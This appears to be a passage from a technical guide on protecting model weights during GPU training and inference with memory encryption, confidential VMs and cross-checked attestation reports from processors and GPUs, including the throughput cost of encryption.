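For bare-metal GPU training, the operator should turn on TME with bypass off, or TSME, and rely on physical security for whatever memory encryption doesn't cover. GPU confidential computing isn't available without a confidential VM, so the weights cross PCIe and NVLink in plain text. Guards and tamper checks therefore have to cover the GPU boards and PCIe slots as well as the DIMMs.

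Moving the training into confidential VMs would protect PCIe and, on Blackwell, NVLink. But at the measured losses of 10% to 32%, a 30-day run would take 3 to 14 days longer. Confidential VMs would also rule out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards exchange data directly with GPU memory and is important for training across many servers. A company may have to accept these drawbacks if it trains a valuable model on someone else's machines, but it has little reason to do so in its own guarded data centre.

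**GPU inference in confidential VMs.** The host should run TDX or SEV-SNP with GPU confidential computing turned on, and keep its ordinary memory encrypted where the platform allows both. A model that needs several GPUs should run on Blackwell rather than Hopper, because only Blackwell encrypts NVLink. It should also use no more GPUs than it needs. MiniMax-M2.7 on four B200s had 94% of the throughput it had on eight, and lost half as much to encryption.

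The model's owner should release the decryption key only after checking the attestation reports from both the processor and the GPUs and confirming that they come from the same known machine, because *TEE.fail* showed that an attacker can pass off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own. An interposer on the host's DIMMs still threatens this server, so the server belongs in a guarded rack too.

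TME and TSME protect a server best when it runs inference only on its processors, because the weights stay in host DRAM and never travel to a GPU. If the model fits in one processor's memory, the operator should run a separate copy on each processor, which keeps the weights off the link between them and is usually faster. The operator should check separately whether any CXL memory is encrypted. If the customer doesn't trust the host, the server also needs TDX or SEV-SNP.
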